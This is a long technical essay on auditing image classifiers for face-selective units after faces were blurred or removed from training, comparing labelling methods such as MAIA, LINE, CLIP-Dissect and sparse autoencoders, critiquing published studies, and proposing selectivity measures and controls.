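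*AnyBottle* (2026) includes the instructions for a compact version of the MAIA agent. The agent can fetch the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate images from a text prompt, edit an image, and measure the unit's activation on the result. After 25 rounds, it is prompted for a final description and a short label. To test a suspected face channel, it could generate a portrait, replace the face with a smooth oval while leaving the hair, and check whether the activation falls. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can also reuse the results of earlier experiments in later ones.

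These experiments are expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid about $65 to run MAIA on 100 channels from a 2,048-channel layer of ResNet-50, and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. The first run produced no description for about 10 of the channels and 20 of the transformer units, so they had to rerun those. At the ResNet-50 price, describing the whole layer would cost about $1,300. An auditor should therefore use an agent only on the few units that a cheaper method has already picked out.

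*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model proposes a concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. The language model uses the scores so far to propose the next concept. After ten rounds, it also proposes a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. One unit started with the label "pool table", but the loop found that it responded more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from standard vocabularies.

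LINE only needs a unit's activations, so an auditor can use it even if the developer won't share the network's weights. But it starts from a list of ImageNet class names, few of which refer to people, so it may never propose faces. An auditor looking for faces should add them to that list.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods work best when a single unit responds to a concept and to nothing else. But often a unit responds to several unrelated things, like the dog faces and cupcakes above, or a concept is spread over so many units that none stands out.

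Bau and colleagues showed how much a search can miss when concepts are spread across units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces the activations at each position with 256 weighted mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can reverse it and give exactly the same output. Yet the number of different concepts that Network Dissection matched to a unit fell by 80%.

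A sparse autoencoder tries to find the mixtures that do correspond to single concepts. It is a small network that the auditor trains on the activations of one layer. In a common design, an encoder turns the activations a into a much longer list of features z, and sets all but the K largest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

z = TopK(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make the rebuilt activations â as close as possible to a. Each feature's column in W_d is the pattern of activations that the feature adds when it is active. Since only K features can be active at once, training favours patterns that each explain a lot about an image.

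Suppose a layer has two channels. The first responds to wheels and faces, the second responds to text and faces, and a picture of a face produces the activations (4, 3). Without a pattern for faces, an autoencoder would need two features to rebuild these activations, 4 × (1, 0) for wheels and 3 × (0, 1) for text. If its dictionary also contains the pattern (0.8, 0.6), it can use 5 × (0.8, 0.6) instead. This feature is specific to faces, even though neither channel is. With K set to 1, it is the only feature that can rebuild the activations exactly.

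Real dictionaries are far larger. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used one with 16,384 features, 16 of them active at a time, on a small classifier-style network. For CLIP, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that larger dictionaries produced more features that respond to a single kind of content.

Auditors should be careful with scores for how "pure" a feature is. A common one uses a separate image encoder to measure how similar the images that activate the feature are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tested this with CLIP and with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. The scores depended strongly on the encoder, because some encoders give even unrelated images similar lists of numbers. An auditor should still look at the exemplars of any feature that seems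 to represent faces.

The result also depends on the autoencoder's training images. If few of them show faces, the autoencoder may never learn a face feature. If many do, the autoencoder has been trained on the removed concept, so a face feature shows that the layer's activations contain information about faces, but not that the network had already separated faces from other content.

Sparse autoencoders are most useful when individual units often respond to several things, as in encoders such as CLIP and DINO, or when an auditor suspects a concept is present but finds no unit for it. Labelling 16,384 features with an agent at 65 cents each would cost more than $10,000, which is too expensive for most audits, so it makes sense to label them with CLIP-Dissect first and use an agent only on the few that matter.

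### Testing whether a label is correct

Researchers have usually tested labels by showing people a unit's strongest exemplars and asking whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows why this is not enough. For example, a unit that responds to pets might be tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It would be active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
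|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a unit responds to pets, raters who see only the images that activate it would accept "animal", which is too broad, as readily as "pet". Scoring a label only on the images that fit it fails to rule out labels that are too narrow, because "dog" and "cat" then score as well as "pet". IoU gives a perfect score only to the correct label.

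The same paper turned this into two checks on 18 ways of scoring a label. One check removed half the images with the correct label, and the other added random images until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Tests that use generated images tend to favour labels that are too narrow. A benchmark called *CoSy* (2024) generates pictures from a label and checks whether the unit responds to them more than to other images. A unit that responds to all pets will respond to pictures of dogs, so "dog" will score well. LINE averages 0.95 out of 1 on this benchmark, ahead of CLIP-Dissect on every network tested. But LINE also chooses its labels by how strongly the unit responds to generated pictures, so the benchmark measures much the same thing that LINE maximises.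 When Zaigrajew and colleagues used correlation instead, LINE still came first overall, but an earlier method called Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both networks trained to recognise scenes.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested labels against all of a unit's activations, not just the highest. For each label, they measured the correlation between the unit's activation and whether the image fitted the label, using the ImageNet validation images. They first used SigLIP, an image-text model, to judge the fit, which was cheap enough that they could compare many methods. They then paid people to judge the five that did best among those giving one concept per unit. The table shows the results for five methods, with the human results averaged over both networks and two ways of combining the ratings.

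| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | Vision transformer, automatic | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | not tested |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

MILAN did worse than Network Dissection here, although its descriptions had agreed better with human ones. The two results can differ because the human descriptions were of the 15 strongest exemplars, and a phrase can fit those well without predicting how the unit responds to other images. The vision transformer results are somewhat unfair to both methods, which are designed for a map of activations but were given a single repeated number.

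Linear Explanations, which did best, fits its labels to the whole range of activations. It can also describe a unit that responds to several things as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but the table shows its results with one concept per unit. Still, a correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes by the judges, who gave the wrong answer for about 13% of images in a trial.

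An error rate of 13% is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, judges with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but wrongly mark about 129 others. An auditor who pays people to inspect exemplars should have several people rate each image and include some images with known answers.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler methods partly because the two systems concentrate on the strongest activations. This problem is especially likely to affect an audit for a removed concept, because in a network trained without faces, like the one Xu and colleagues built, even the face-selective channels may respond to faces only slightly more than to other things. A set of 15 exemplars is only 0.03% of the 50,000 validation images, so a channel that responds most to dogs and a little less to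 people could easily get the label "dogs", and the keyword search would miss it.

Auditors can guard against this because, unlike most people who label units, they know in advance which concept they are looking for. Without labelling any units, they can calculate how strongly each unit's activation correlates with the presence of a face across all the test images. For ImageNet, the face boxes that Yang and colleagues drew already show which images contain faces. The labels and exemplars are then most useful for finding what else the units with the highest correlations respond to.

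## An example: twelve networks trained on ImageNet with blurred faces

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, their captioning method, to search twelve image classifiers for units that respond to human faces. Yang and colleagues had trained and released these classifiers, using their version of ImageNet with blurred faces. For comparison, Hernandez and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary ImageNet from torchvision, a public library of vision models.

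The researchers captioned some of the convolutional channels in each network trained on blurred faces and the same channels in its ordinary counterpart. The exemplar sets contained only unblurred images. They then selected the channels whose captions contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and inspected them by hand.

The purpose of the inspection was to remove false matches. In an earlier test, for example, MILAN had captioned one unit "Dog noses". It had captioned another "Faces of things", which a person had described as "heads and balloons". This search would have returned both captions.

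After the inspection, the researchers counted 213 face-selective channels in the ordinary networks, or about 18 per network. They counted exactly one third fewer in the networks trained with blurred faces, 142 in total or about 12 per network. They plotted the counts for each architecture, but their text gives only the totals and doesn't list the architectures.

The paper also doesn't give the number of channels captioned, so a reader can't tell what share of them responded to faces. The 142 channels would be about 1.2% of the total if 1,000 were captioned per network, and about 6% if 200 were.

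The captioned channels were "the same" only in their position in each network. Two networks that start from different random weights generally don't learn the same content in the same channel, so the counts don't show that 71 particular channels lost their response to faces.

### What the two counts support

The audit gives good evidence that the blurred networks contain channels whose strongest exemplars show clear faces, because the researchers looked at those exemplars themselves. It gives less information about how selective the channels are. Hernandez and colleagues don't state how many of the 15 exemplars had to show a face, whether the inspectors knew which network a channel came from, or how much more strongly each channel responded to faces than to other content. A channel with a slight preference for faces, like the two that Xu and colleagues found in their network trained without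 faces, could count as much as a strong face detector.

The fall of one third is less certain, because inspection can't recover face channels whose captions were too vague for the keyword search to find. If the search missed the same share of face channels in both groups, the true fall would still be one third. But face channels in the networks trained on blurred faces might have more mixed exemplars and so be harder to caption. The table uses invented detection rates to show how much this could matter.

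| Share of face channels the search finds | Ordinary networks | Blurred networks | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in both | 355 | 237 | Falls by a third |
| 60% in ordinary, 40% in blurred | 355 | 355 | None |
| 40% in ordinary, 60% in blurred | 533 | 237 | Falls by more than half |

Hernandez and colleagues don't estimate these rates in the main text or the appendices. Their general test of MILAN measured how closely its captions matched human descriptions, which doesn't show how many face channels a five-word search would find.

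Chance variation between training runs may also explain part of the fall. Channels in one network are not independent of each other, so comparing the twelve pairs of networks is safer than relying on the totals, however large they are. Ignoring ties, each pair would be equally likely to show a rise or a fall if blurring made no difference. At least ten of the twelve pairs would then change in the same direction only about 4% of the time, and at least nine about 15% of the time. Readers can apply this test to the plotted counts.

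Even if the number of face channels fell in every pair, that would not prove that blurring was the cause, because the two groups of networks came from different sources. Yang and colleagues trained all of theirs with one procedure, lasting 90 passes through the data, and any difference between it and torchvision's could change the number of face channels. They also used that procedure to train versions on unblurred images, and comparing the two sets would have isolated the effect of blurring much better.

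The audit also can't show where the remaining 142 channels came from. Blurred heads, missed faces and animal faces are possible sources, and some face-selective units appear even in untrained networks. Hernandez and colleagues included no untrained networks in their comparison.

Finally, they introduced the audit by asking how far blurring reduces models' "reliance on images of humans", but counting units can't measure reliance. Measuring it would have required an ablation, which they ran for text channels in the same paper but not for the face channels.

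Yang and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence about how much the fall matters in practice. They took networks pretrained on blurred or ordinary images and trained them further to classify face attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The two kinds performed about equally well, which suggests that starting with fewer face channels was not much of a handicap. The result doesn't show that the blurred networks already had the features they needed, because the further training used clear faces and could change the networks' weights.

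### Channels that appeared to prefer female or Asian faces

When Hernandez and colleagues inspected the face channels in the blurred networks, several appeared to respond to particular groups of people. They show the exemplar sets of two channels from one blurred network. One channel seems to respond more strongly to female faces, and the other to Asian faces. In the figure's caption, they write that the channels respond "preferentially (but not exclusively)" to these groups. They are less careful in the main text, where they conclude that blurring doesn't stop models from learning highly specific features for these attributes.

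Fifteen exemplars are weak evidence for such a preference. Suppose half of the clear faces in the test images belong to women, and a channel responds equally to women and men. The chance that at least 12 of its 15 strongest exemplars show women is about 1.8%. Among 142 such channels, two or three should reach 12 by chance, so a researcher who picks out the most striking channels will probably find one.

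Luck is a less plausible explanation for the channel that seems to respond selectively to Asian faces. If a tenth of the faces in the test images were Asian, a channel unaffected by race would have eight or more among its top 15 only about three times in 100,000. More likely, the channel responds to something that often appears with those faces in ImageNet. The dataset has a category for kimonos, for example, so a channel that responds to a face above a kimono collar would have many Asian faces in its top 15. Likewise, a channel that responds to lipstick or long hair would have many women.

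The strongest exemplars can also make a small preference look large. Suppose the test images contain 8,500 faces, half of them women's, and a channel's activations follow a bell curve for each gender. If the average for women is higher by 0.3 standard deviations, about 11 of the top 15 faces will be women's. But if an auditor picks one woman's face and one man's face at random, the woman's will produce the higher activation only 58% of the time. It would be accurate to say that this channel responds "preferentially" to women's faces, but not to call it a "female face detector".

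A balanced test could settle the question. The auditor would select the face channels using one set of images, then measure them on a separate set with equal numbers of faces from each group. The auditor should match the groups for pose, lighting, age, image quality and face size, and repeat the test with the hair and clothing cropped out. If the preference disappears after cropping, the channel was probably responding to something around the face.

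For each channel, the auditor can then calculate how often a random face from one group produces a higher activation than a random face from the other. A channel that responds equally to both groups would score 50%. Testing 142 channels for two attributes takes 284 tests, so the threshold for a finding has to account for chance results. With 100 faces per group, a channel would need a score of about 65% to be significant after a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 per group, about 55% would be enough, so the test would usually detect the channel in the example above.

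A positive result would show that a channel responds more strongly to one group, but the auditor would still need an ablation to find out whether that channel causes the network to treat the groups differently.

### How the wording of the claim changed

The audit's main claim differs between versions of the work, all from 2022. In the abstract of a preprint, Hernandez and colleagues wrote that MILAN had found "neurons sensitive to protected categories like race and gender". Hernandez used the same words in the abstract of his master's thesis, submitted in March. The conference abstract and the April revision of the online abstract instead describe neurons "sensitive to human faces".

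The later wording fits the evidence better. The claim about faces rests on 142 channels the researchers inspected, while the claim about race and gender rests on a few exemplar sets with no balanced test. The earlier abstracts also said the datasets were intended to obscure race and gender, but Yang and colleagues' aim was privacy.

In MIT CSAIL's news report, Hernandez reasonably presented the preference for demographic groups as a hypothesis. But his claim that the models had "never seen a human face before" is very unlikely to be true, because the blurring missed some faces. Even at a tenth of the error rate in ImageNet's hardest categories, a network could process unblurred faces more than 200,000 times over 90 passes through the data, although random cropping would cut some of them out.

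That is still a tiny part of the training's roughly 115 million image presentations. The missed faces may have contributed little to the 142 channels, but the audit can't rule out that they mattered. An accurate description of these models would be "trained on images in which most human faces were blurred".

Hernandez also said "all kinds of facial processing" happens inside the models. The audit found channels that respond to faces, but it didn't test whether the networks could do more, such as tell two people apart.

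### What a repeat would add

A repeat should start by replacing the torchvision networks with ordinary networks trained the same way as the blurred ones. Yang and colleagues trained each architecture three times in each setting, with different random seeds. Counting face channels in all three runs would show how much the count varies when the training images stay the same. If two ordinary networks of the same architecture often differed by six channels, the average fall from 18 to 12 would be much less impressive.

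The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with grey boxes over the faces would make a useful third group. If they had far fewer face channels than the networks trained on blurred faces, a likely source of the extra channels would be what remains visible in a blurred face. If the counts were similar, the auditor should look more closely at what the two datasets share, such as animals and missed faces.

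Testing every convolutional channel against the known face boxes would find candidates that the captions missed, and a second captioning method could help interpret them. Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, uses existing general-purpose models and needs no labelled training data. It would therefore avoid errors from the human descriptions that MILAN was trained on, though it could make its own.

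Testing how well the networks recognise faces would complement the count of face channels. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes several such tests. Networks pretrained on ImageNet averaged 34% accuracy at recognising individual faces, ranging from 26% to 45% across architectures. Like people, most of the networks also lost more accuracy when faces were turned upside down than when objects were. Ordinary ImageNet contains clear faces, so these results don't show what a network learns from blurred ones. Running the same tests on matched blurred and ordinary networks would show whether those with fewer face channels are also worse at recognising faces.

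The computing time depends mostly on whether the auditor can reuse trained networks. Training twelve architectures from scratch in all three settings, with three seeds each, would take 108 runs. Yang and colleagues report that each of their experiments took between one and seven days on machines with up to six graphics processors. At that speed, all the runs would take between 108 and 756 days on one such machine, although an auditor with several machines could do them in parallel.

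## Choosing comparison networks and testing selectivity

Hernandez and colleagues counted 142 face-selective channels in their twelve networks trained on blurred faces. This count can't show how much of the selectivity depends on the training images unless it is compared with the count in untrained networks of the same designs. If the untrained networks had 140 such channels rather than 10, training would account for much less of the selectivity.

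The number of selective units also depends on the criterion. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* reports that 10–20% of final-layer units preferred faces in networks trained to tell faces from objects. The threshold was p < 0.05, which up to one unit in 20 would pass by chance. Xu and colleagues applied a stricter test to whole channels. In one layer, 0.8% of channels passed in their face-deprived network, compared with 1.6% in an ordinary network. The networks and layers differ too, but a looser threshold could change a count more than removing every face from training does. An auditor should therefore apply the same criterion and test images to several networks that differ in known ways.

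### Four comparison networks

A full comparison uses four networks with the same architecture. Each row of the table adds one possible source of face selectivity to the row above.

| Network | Training images | Source of selectivity it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | The architecture, with random weights |
| Concept deleted | Only images without faces | Related content, such as animal faces |
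| Concept blurred | All images, with faces blurred | What remains of a blurred face |
| Concept present | All images, unedited | Clear faces |

Suppose the four networks average 4, 7, 12 and 18 face channels over several training runs. Of the 12 in the network trained on blurred faces, the architecture alone could account for 4, training on other content adds 3, and the blurred faces add 5. Leaving the faces clear would add another 6.

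This subtraction gives only the net change at each step. Training can weaken some face-selective units while it creates others, so the difference can be zero even when units have changed. The auditor should also compare how selective the units are, and train each network several times. Untrained networks take almost no computation to make, so the auditor should use more than one, as Baek and colleagues did with 100.

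The networks being compared must also differ in nothing else. This is hardest to arrange when the developer has deleted images, because deletion shrinks the training set and may eliminate whole categories. The auditor can correct for this by dropping the same categories from the other training sets and then deleting images at random until each category has the same number of images in every set. Deleting an image also removes the body and clothing around the face, so adding networks trained with grey boxes over the faces is useful here too.

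Retraining at several removal rates gives stronger evidence than any single pair of networks. The auditor keeps every image but blurs the faces in 0%, 50%, 90%, 99% or 100% of the images that contain them, so only the number of clear faces changes between rates. The auditor trains several networks at each rate. If selectivity falls steadily as the rate rises, this dose effect is strong evidence that clear faces cause part of the selectivity.

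The highest blurring rates also help test whether missed faces matter. About 243,000 ImageNet images show a face, so blurring 99% of them leaves about 2,400 with clear faces. Suppose the blurring also missed about 2,700 faces, as it would at a tenth of the error rate in the hardest categories. The networks at 99% would then train on nearly twice as many clear faces as the networks at 100%. If they were no more selective, missed faces would be an unlikely source of the remaining face channels. This inference would not hold if the effect of clear faces levels off after a few thousand, which the auditor can check by seeing whether selectivity keeps rising as the blurring rate falls from 99% to 50%.

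### Measuring how selective a unit is

Baek and colleagues measure selectivity with a face-selectivity index (FSI), which divides the difference between two average responses by the typical spread of the responses:

FSI = (R_face − R_nonface) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

R_face is the unit's average response to face images, R_nonface is its average response to all other images, and each σ is a standard deviation. An index of 0 means the two averages are equal. Studies of monkey neurons report a similar quantity as d′.

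Xu and colleagues use a ratio instead, dividing the average response to faces by the average response to the next-strongest category:

ratio = R_face / R_next

Suppose a unit has the following average responses, with a standard deviation of 4 across face images and 3 across the others.

| Faces | Hands | Chairs | Horns | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The average over the four non-face categories is 5, so the index is (12 − 5) / √((16 + 9) / 2), or about 1.98. The ratio is 12/8, or 1.5.

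Either measure can change while the other stays the same. If every response were 10 higher, the index would stay at 1.98 but the ratio would fall to 22/18, or 1.22. If the responses varied twice as much from image to image, the ratio would stay the same and the index would halve. The ratio is also very sensitive to the choice of categories. Without the hands, for example, it would rise to 12/5, or 2.4. The ratio has no clear meaning for directions or other mixtures of channels whose values can be negative. Reporting both measures, with the full list of test categories, makes the result much easier to compare with other work.

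Two papers can use the same name for different formulas, so readers should check the formula itself. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* also calls its measure an FSI, but divides the difference between the two averages by their sum. For the invented unit, that gives 7/17, or 0.41. Cutoffs also vary. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* required a neuron to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits. The invented unit responds 2.4 times as strongly to faces as to the average non-face image, but it would fail a twofold test against hands.

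A third measure, lifetime sparseness, takes account of every category. Xu and colleagues first rescale a channel's average responses to run from 0 to 1, then calculate

S = (Σ r_i / n)² / (Σ r_i² / n)

where r_i is the rescaled response to category i and n is the number of categories. A channel that responds to only one category scores 1/n, and one that responds almost equally to nearly all of them scores close to 1. If the rescaling sets the lowest response to 0 and the highest to 1, the invented unit scores about 0.52.

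Whichever measure the auditor chooses, some units will score highly by luck, so the auditor should use half the test images to select units and the other half to measure them.

### Face-selective units without any training

Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and recorded its responses to greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and used 200 images per class to select units. They counted a unit (a single position within a channel) as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any other class (two-sided P < 0.001). They found 250 ± 63 such units (mean and standard deviation over 100 networks) among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer.

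They did not correct the threshold for the number of units tested, so some false positives are likely. If a unit responded alike to faces and to another class, it would pass a two-sided test at 0.001 in the face-preferring direction with probability 0.0005. The expected number of false positives is therefore at most

43,264 × 0.0005 ≈ 22

The figure is "at most" 22 because a unit has to beat every other class, which is harder than beating one. The observed average is more than eleven times as high, so chance differences between the sampled images can't explain most of the 250 units. However, 22 is an average, and a single network could have many more false positives. They would tend to occur in clusters because neighbouring positions apply the same filter to overlapping parts of the image.

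A unit can pass the test with weak selectivity. With 200 images per class, a unit has about an even chance of passing against another class if its average response to faces is a third of a standard deviation higher. For such a unit, a random face would produce a stronger response than a random image from the other class only about 59% of the time. Still, the average index of the untrained units did not differ significantly from that of 158 face-selective neurons in monkeys, but the two distributions had different shapes.

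Two kinds of altered image were used to test whether the units responded only to parts or textures. Scrambled faces rearrange small pieces of a face, while texture-matched images keep the statistics of its texture but not its layout. The units responded much more to intact faces than to either kind, and no more to the altered faces than to other objects. However, the units appear to have been selected partly for responding more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. If so, the result for scrambled faces was largely guaranteed, and the texture-matched images are better evidence. The units also responded more strongly to faces from four sets not used in the selection, including computer-generated faces.

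These networks also have units selective for things other than faces. Baek and colleagues generated preferred images for 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When they tested untrained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for 39 classes, including a flower called the gazania. Classes whose images formed a tighter cluster in the network's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). An auditor should therefore count units for several other concepts. If an untrained network has as many gazania units as face units, the auditor doesn't need an explanation specific to faces.

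### Training can lower selectivity

Baek and colleagues next trained networks on three sets of images. They made the first by choosing 500 ImageNet classes in which they saw no recognisable faces. The second was the original ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and the third added a class of face images to it.

Training on the face-reduced set lowered the selectivity index of the face units below its untrained level. The face-reduced networks also had fewer face-selective units than networks trained with faces. The researchers tested face detection by training a support vector machine, a simple kind of probe, on the responses of the face-selective units. It was less accurate for the face-reduced networks than for the untrained ones.

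Face selectivity can be lower in a trained network than in an untrained one. If an audited network has fewer face units than an untrained one, the removal may have worked, but ordinary training could have had the same effect. Baek and colleagues found that selectivity fell after training on the original ImageNet, which contains plenty of faces, as well as after training on a face-reduced set, so the absence of faces can't be the only reason for the fall. The reported effect size was larger for the original set, at 0.82 compared with 0.68.

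Selectivity rose above the untrained level only when a face class was added to the training set. According to the paper, this class contained the face images "used in the current study", so the networks may have trained on some of the pictures later used to test them. The class also gave the networks a label for faces, which ordinary ImageNet lacks. The rise could come from familiar images, the label, or greater exposure to faces in general. The three training sets also had different numbers of classes, so they differed in more than the amount of exposure to faces.

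### Face channels in a network trained without faces

Xu and colleagues trained an AlexNet on their copy of ImageNet without faces and compared it with the standard pretrained version. They tested both networks with photographs of faces and 204 object categories, averaging each channel's activation over its positions. A channel in the last convolutional layer counted as face-selective if its response to faces was significantly higher than its response to the next-strongest category, after a Bonferroni correction.

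| Measure | Face-deprived network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Average ratio | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Range of ratios | 1.22–1.36 | 1.43–6.66 |
| Average lifetime sparseness | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The difference in the channels' strength is much more informative than the difference in their number, two versus four. The deprived network's two channels had high sparseness scores, meaning they responded to many categories, and neither would pass a twofold test. But one of the ordinary network's four channels had a ratio of 1.43, so a face channel can be weak even when the training set includes faces.

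The result held when Xu and colleagues trained five more copies of the deprived network. Each had one or two face-selective channels, which were less selective than those in the ordinary network. The channels also responded more strongly to faces than to tools in a separate set of images designed for finding face-selective areas in the human brain.

Yet any category might have about one or two selective channels. The test used 205 categories and the layer has 256 channels, so if each channel's strongest category were random, each category would come first in about 1.25 channels (256/205) on average. Requiring a significant difference would reduce that number, and some categories are easier to distinguish than others. Still, to show that faces are special in the deprived network, Xu and colleagues would have needed to report how many channels were selective for each of the other 204 categories.

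The two training sets also differed in more than faces, which weakens the comparison with the ordinary network. The ordinary network was trained on nearly twice as many images, in 1,000 categories instead of 736. More images and categories could make channels more selective for many concepts, including faces. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network trained on the same 736 categories and the same number of images per category, but with the faces left in.

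Xu and colleagues also turned 20 faces upside down. In the ordinary network, the two most selective channels responded more strongly to the upright versions, but in the deprived network they found no significant difference. A direct test of the contrast between the networks was significant (p = 0.012), which is better evidence that the networks differ than finding an effect in one and none in the other. With only 20 faces, though, a small effect in the deprived network could easily go undetected.

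### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Baek and colleagues found that training without faces weakened selectivity, while Xu and colleagues concluded that face-selective channels can emerge without any experience of faces. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things against different baselines.

| | Baek and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One position within a channel | Whole channel, averaged over positions |
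| Threshold | P < 0.001, uncorrected | P < 0.05, Bonferroni-corrected |
| Faces compared with | Scrambled faces and four kinds of object | 204 kinds of object |
| Test pictures | Greyscale, matched for size and position | Ordinary photographs |
| How they removed faces | Chose 500 classes by eye | Screened each image with a detector and two raters |
| Main comparison | Untrained network | Network trained on ordinary ImageNet |

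The definition of a unit makes a large difference. A channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions. Suppose 168 of them respond to every image with an activation of 10, while one responds to faces with 20 and to everything else with 10. If each position counts as a unit, that one is clearly a face unit. If the unit is the average over the channel, its response is 10.06 to faces and 10 to other images, so the preference almost disappears. Baek and colleagues found that their face units were not concentrated in particular channels, so averaging would probably hide many of them.

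The baselines matter just as much. Baek and colleagues showed that networks trained without faces still had face units but were less selective than untrained networks. Xu and colleagues showed that their deprived network was less selective than an ordinary one but did not report a comparison with untrained networks, so it could have been less selective than those too. Testing all four comparison networks with both definitions of a unit would settle this.

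The results for upside-down faces conflict more directly. Baek and colleagues found that units in untrained networks responded less to upside-down faces. One possible reason is that these units have fixed positions. Turning a picture upside down moves the eyes away from where a unit responded to them, but a channel's average includes every position and may hardly change. A weaker response to upside-down faces therefore doesn't prove that a network learned from faces.

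### Testing what a unit prefers

A unit that responds much more strongly to faces than to any other test category may still be responding to a property that faces share with other things. The auditor can narrow down which property it is by testing images that keep some properties of a face but not others.

| Test images | What they share with a human face | What a strong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
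| Animal faces | Eyes above a nose and mouth | Animals in the training data may be the source |
| Upside-down faces | All the parts and textures | The upright arrangement matters little |
| Scrambled faces | Small pieces of the face | The unit responds to parts or textures |
| Face-like objects | A rough arrangement of parts | The unit responds to that layout, or to shapes that resemble eyes |
| Bodies with hidden faces | Hair, clothing and posture | The unit responds to what surrounds a face |
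| Clocks and fruit | A round outline | The unit responds to shape |

Several of these tests come from research on face cells, neurons in monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman note that face cells also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells in two monkeys responded to the part of a picture where a body implied a face should be, even if something else was there. Bodies with hidden faces are therefore an essential test for networks trained on blurred images, because the bodies in those images stayed sharp.

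Each altered image also needs its own control, such as scrambled objects for scrambled faces. Scrambling adds edges and may lower a channel's response to everything, so comparing only intact and scrambled faces can mislead. Suppose a channel's average activation is 20 for faces, 12 for scrambled faces, 10 for objects and 4 for scrambled objects. Scrambling lowers the response to faces by 40%, but it lowers the advantage of faces over objects by only 20%, from 10 to 8. Because most of the preference survives, the channel is probably responding mainly to the parts of a face.

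In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) used this kind of control with objects in which people see a face, such as a belt whose holes look like eyes. They recorded from two visual regions in eight monkeys and compared responses to 100 face-like objects and 100 objects of the same kinds that did not look like faces. Neurons that were more selective for faces also tended to be more selective for the face-like objects, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.61 in the two regions.

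Most of that preference came from individual parts. The researchers cut each picture into quarters, and the quarters containing the "eyes", shown alone, accounted for 75% and 78% of the neurons' preference for the full picture. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face depended far more on the arrangement of the parts, with the same quarters accounting for only 15.5%. So a channel whose exemplar set is full of faces may still be responding to dark round spots.

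Responses to ordinary objects can also partly predict a preference for faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues found in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* that a neuron's responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a model of each neuron using only its responses to images without real or illusory faces. The models predicted the neurons' preference for face-like objects, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76. But the models used features from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, and the faces in that dataset may have improved those features.

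An auditor could adapt this method to a suspected face channel by using features from the comparison network trained with faces deleted. The auditor would fit a weighted sum of those features to the channel's activations on non-face images, then use that sum to predict its activations on faces. An accurate prediction would mean that features learned from other content are enough to explain the channel's response to faces.

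Later work suggests that this account of face cells is incomplete. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, compared how monkey face cells responded over time to 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For about the first 100 milliseconds, the cells followed the same pattern for faces as for objects. Their tuning to faces then changed, and in one region 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preferences along the main dimensions of the object space. The reversal was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for face-like objects. An ordinary convolutional classifier processes each image in a single pass, so its units cannot switch in this way. The early stage, when the cells follow the same pattern for faces and objects, is therefore probably the closer analogy for audits of such networks.

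A unit that responds weakly to face-like objects may still be a face unit. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports recordings from electrodes in 44 people's brains. Only 21.5% of the sites selective for human faces were also selective for face-like objects, while 89% of the sites selective for face-like objects were also selective for human faces. Auditors can also try the kinds of images in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, which used animal faces, cartoon faces, eyes alone, and face-like objects. A face-selective area of the human brain responded more to all of them than to matched control objects.
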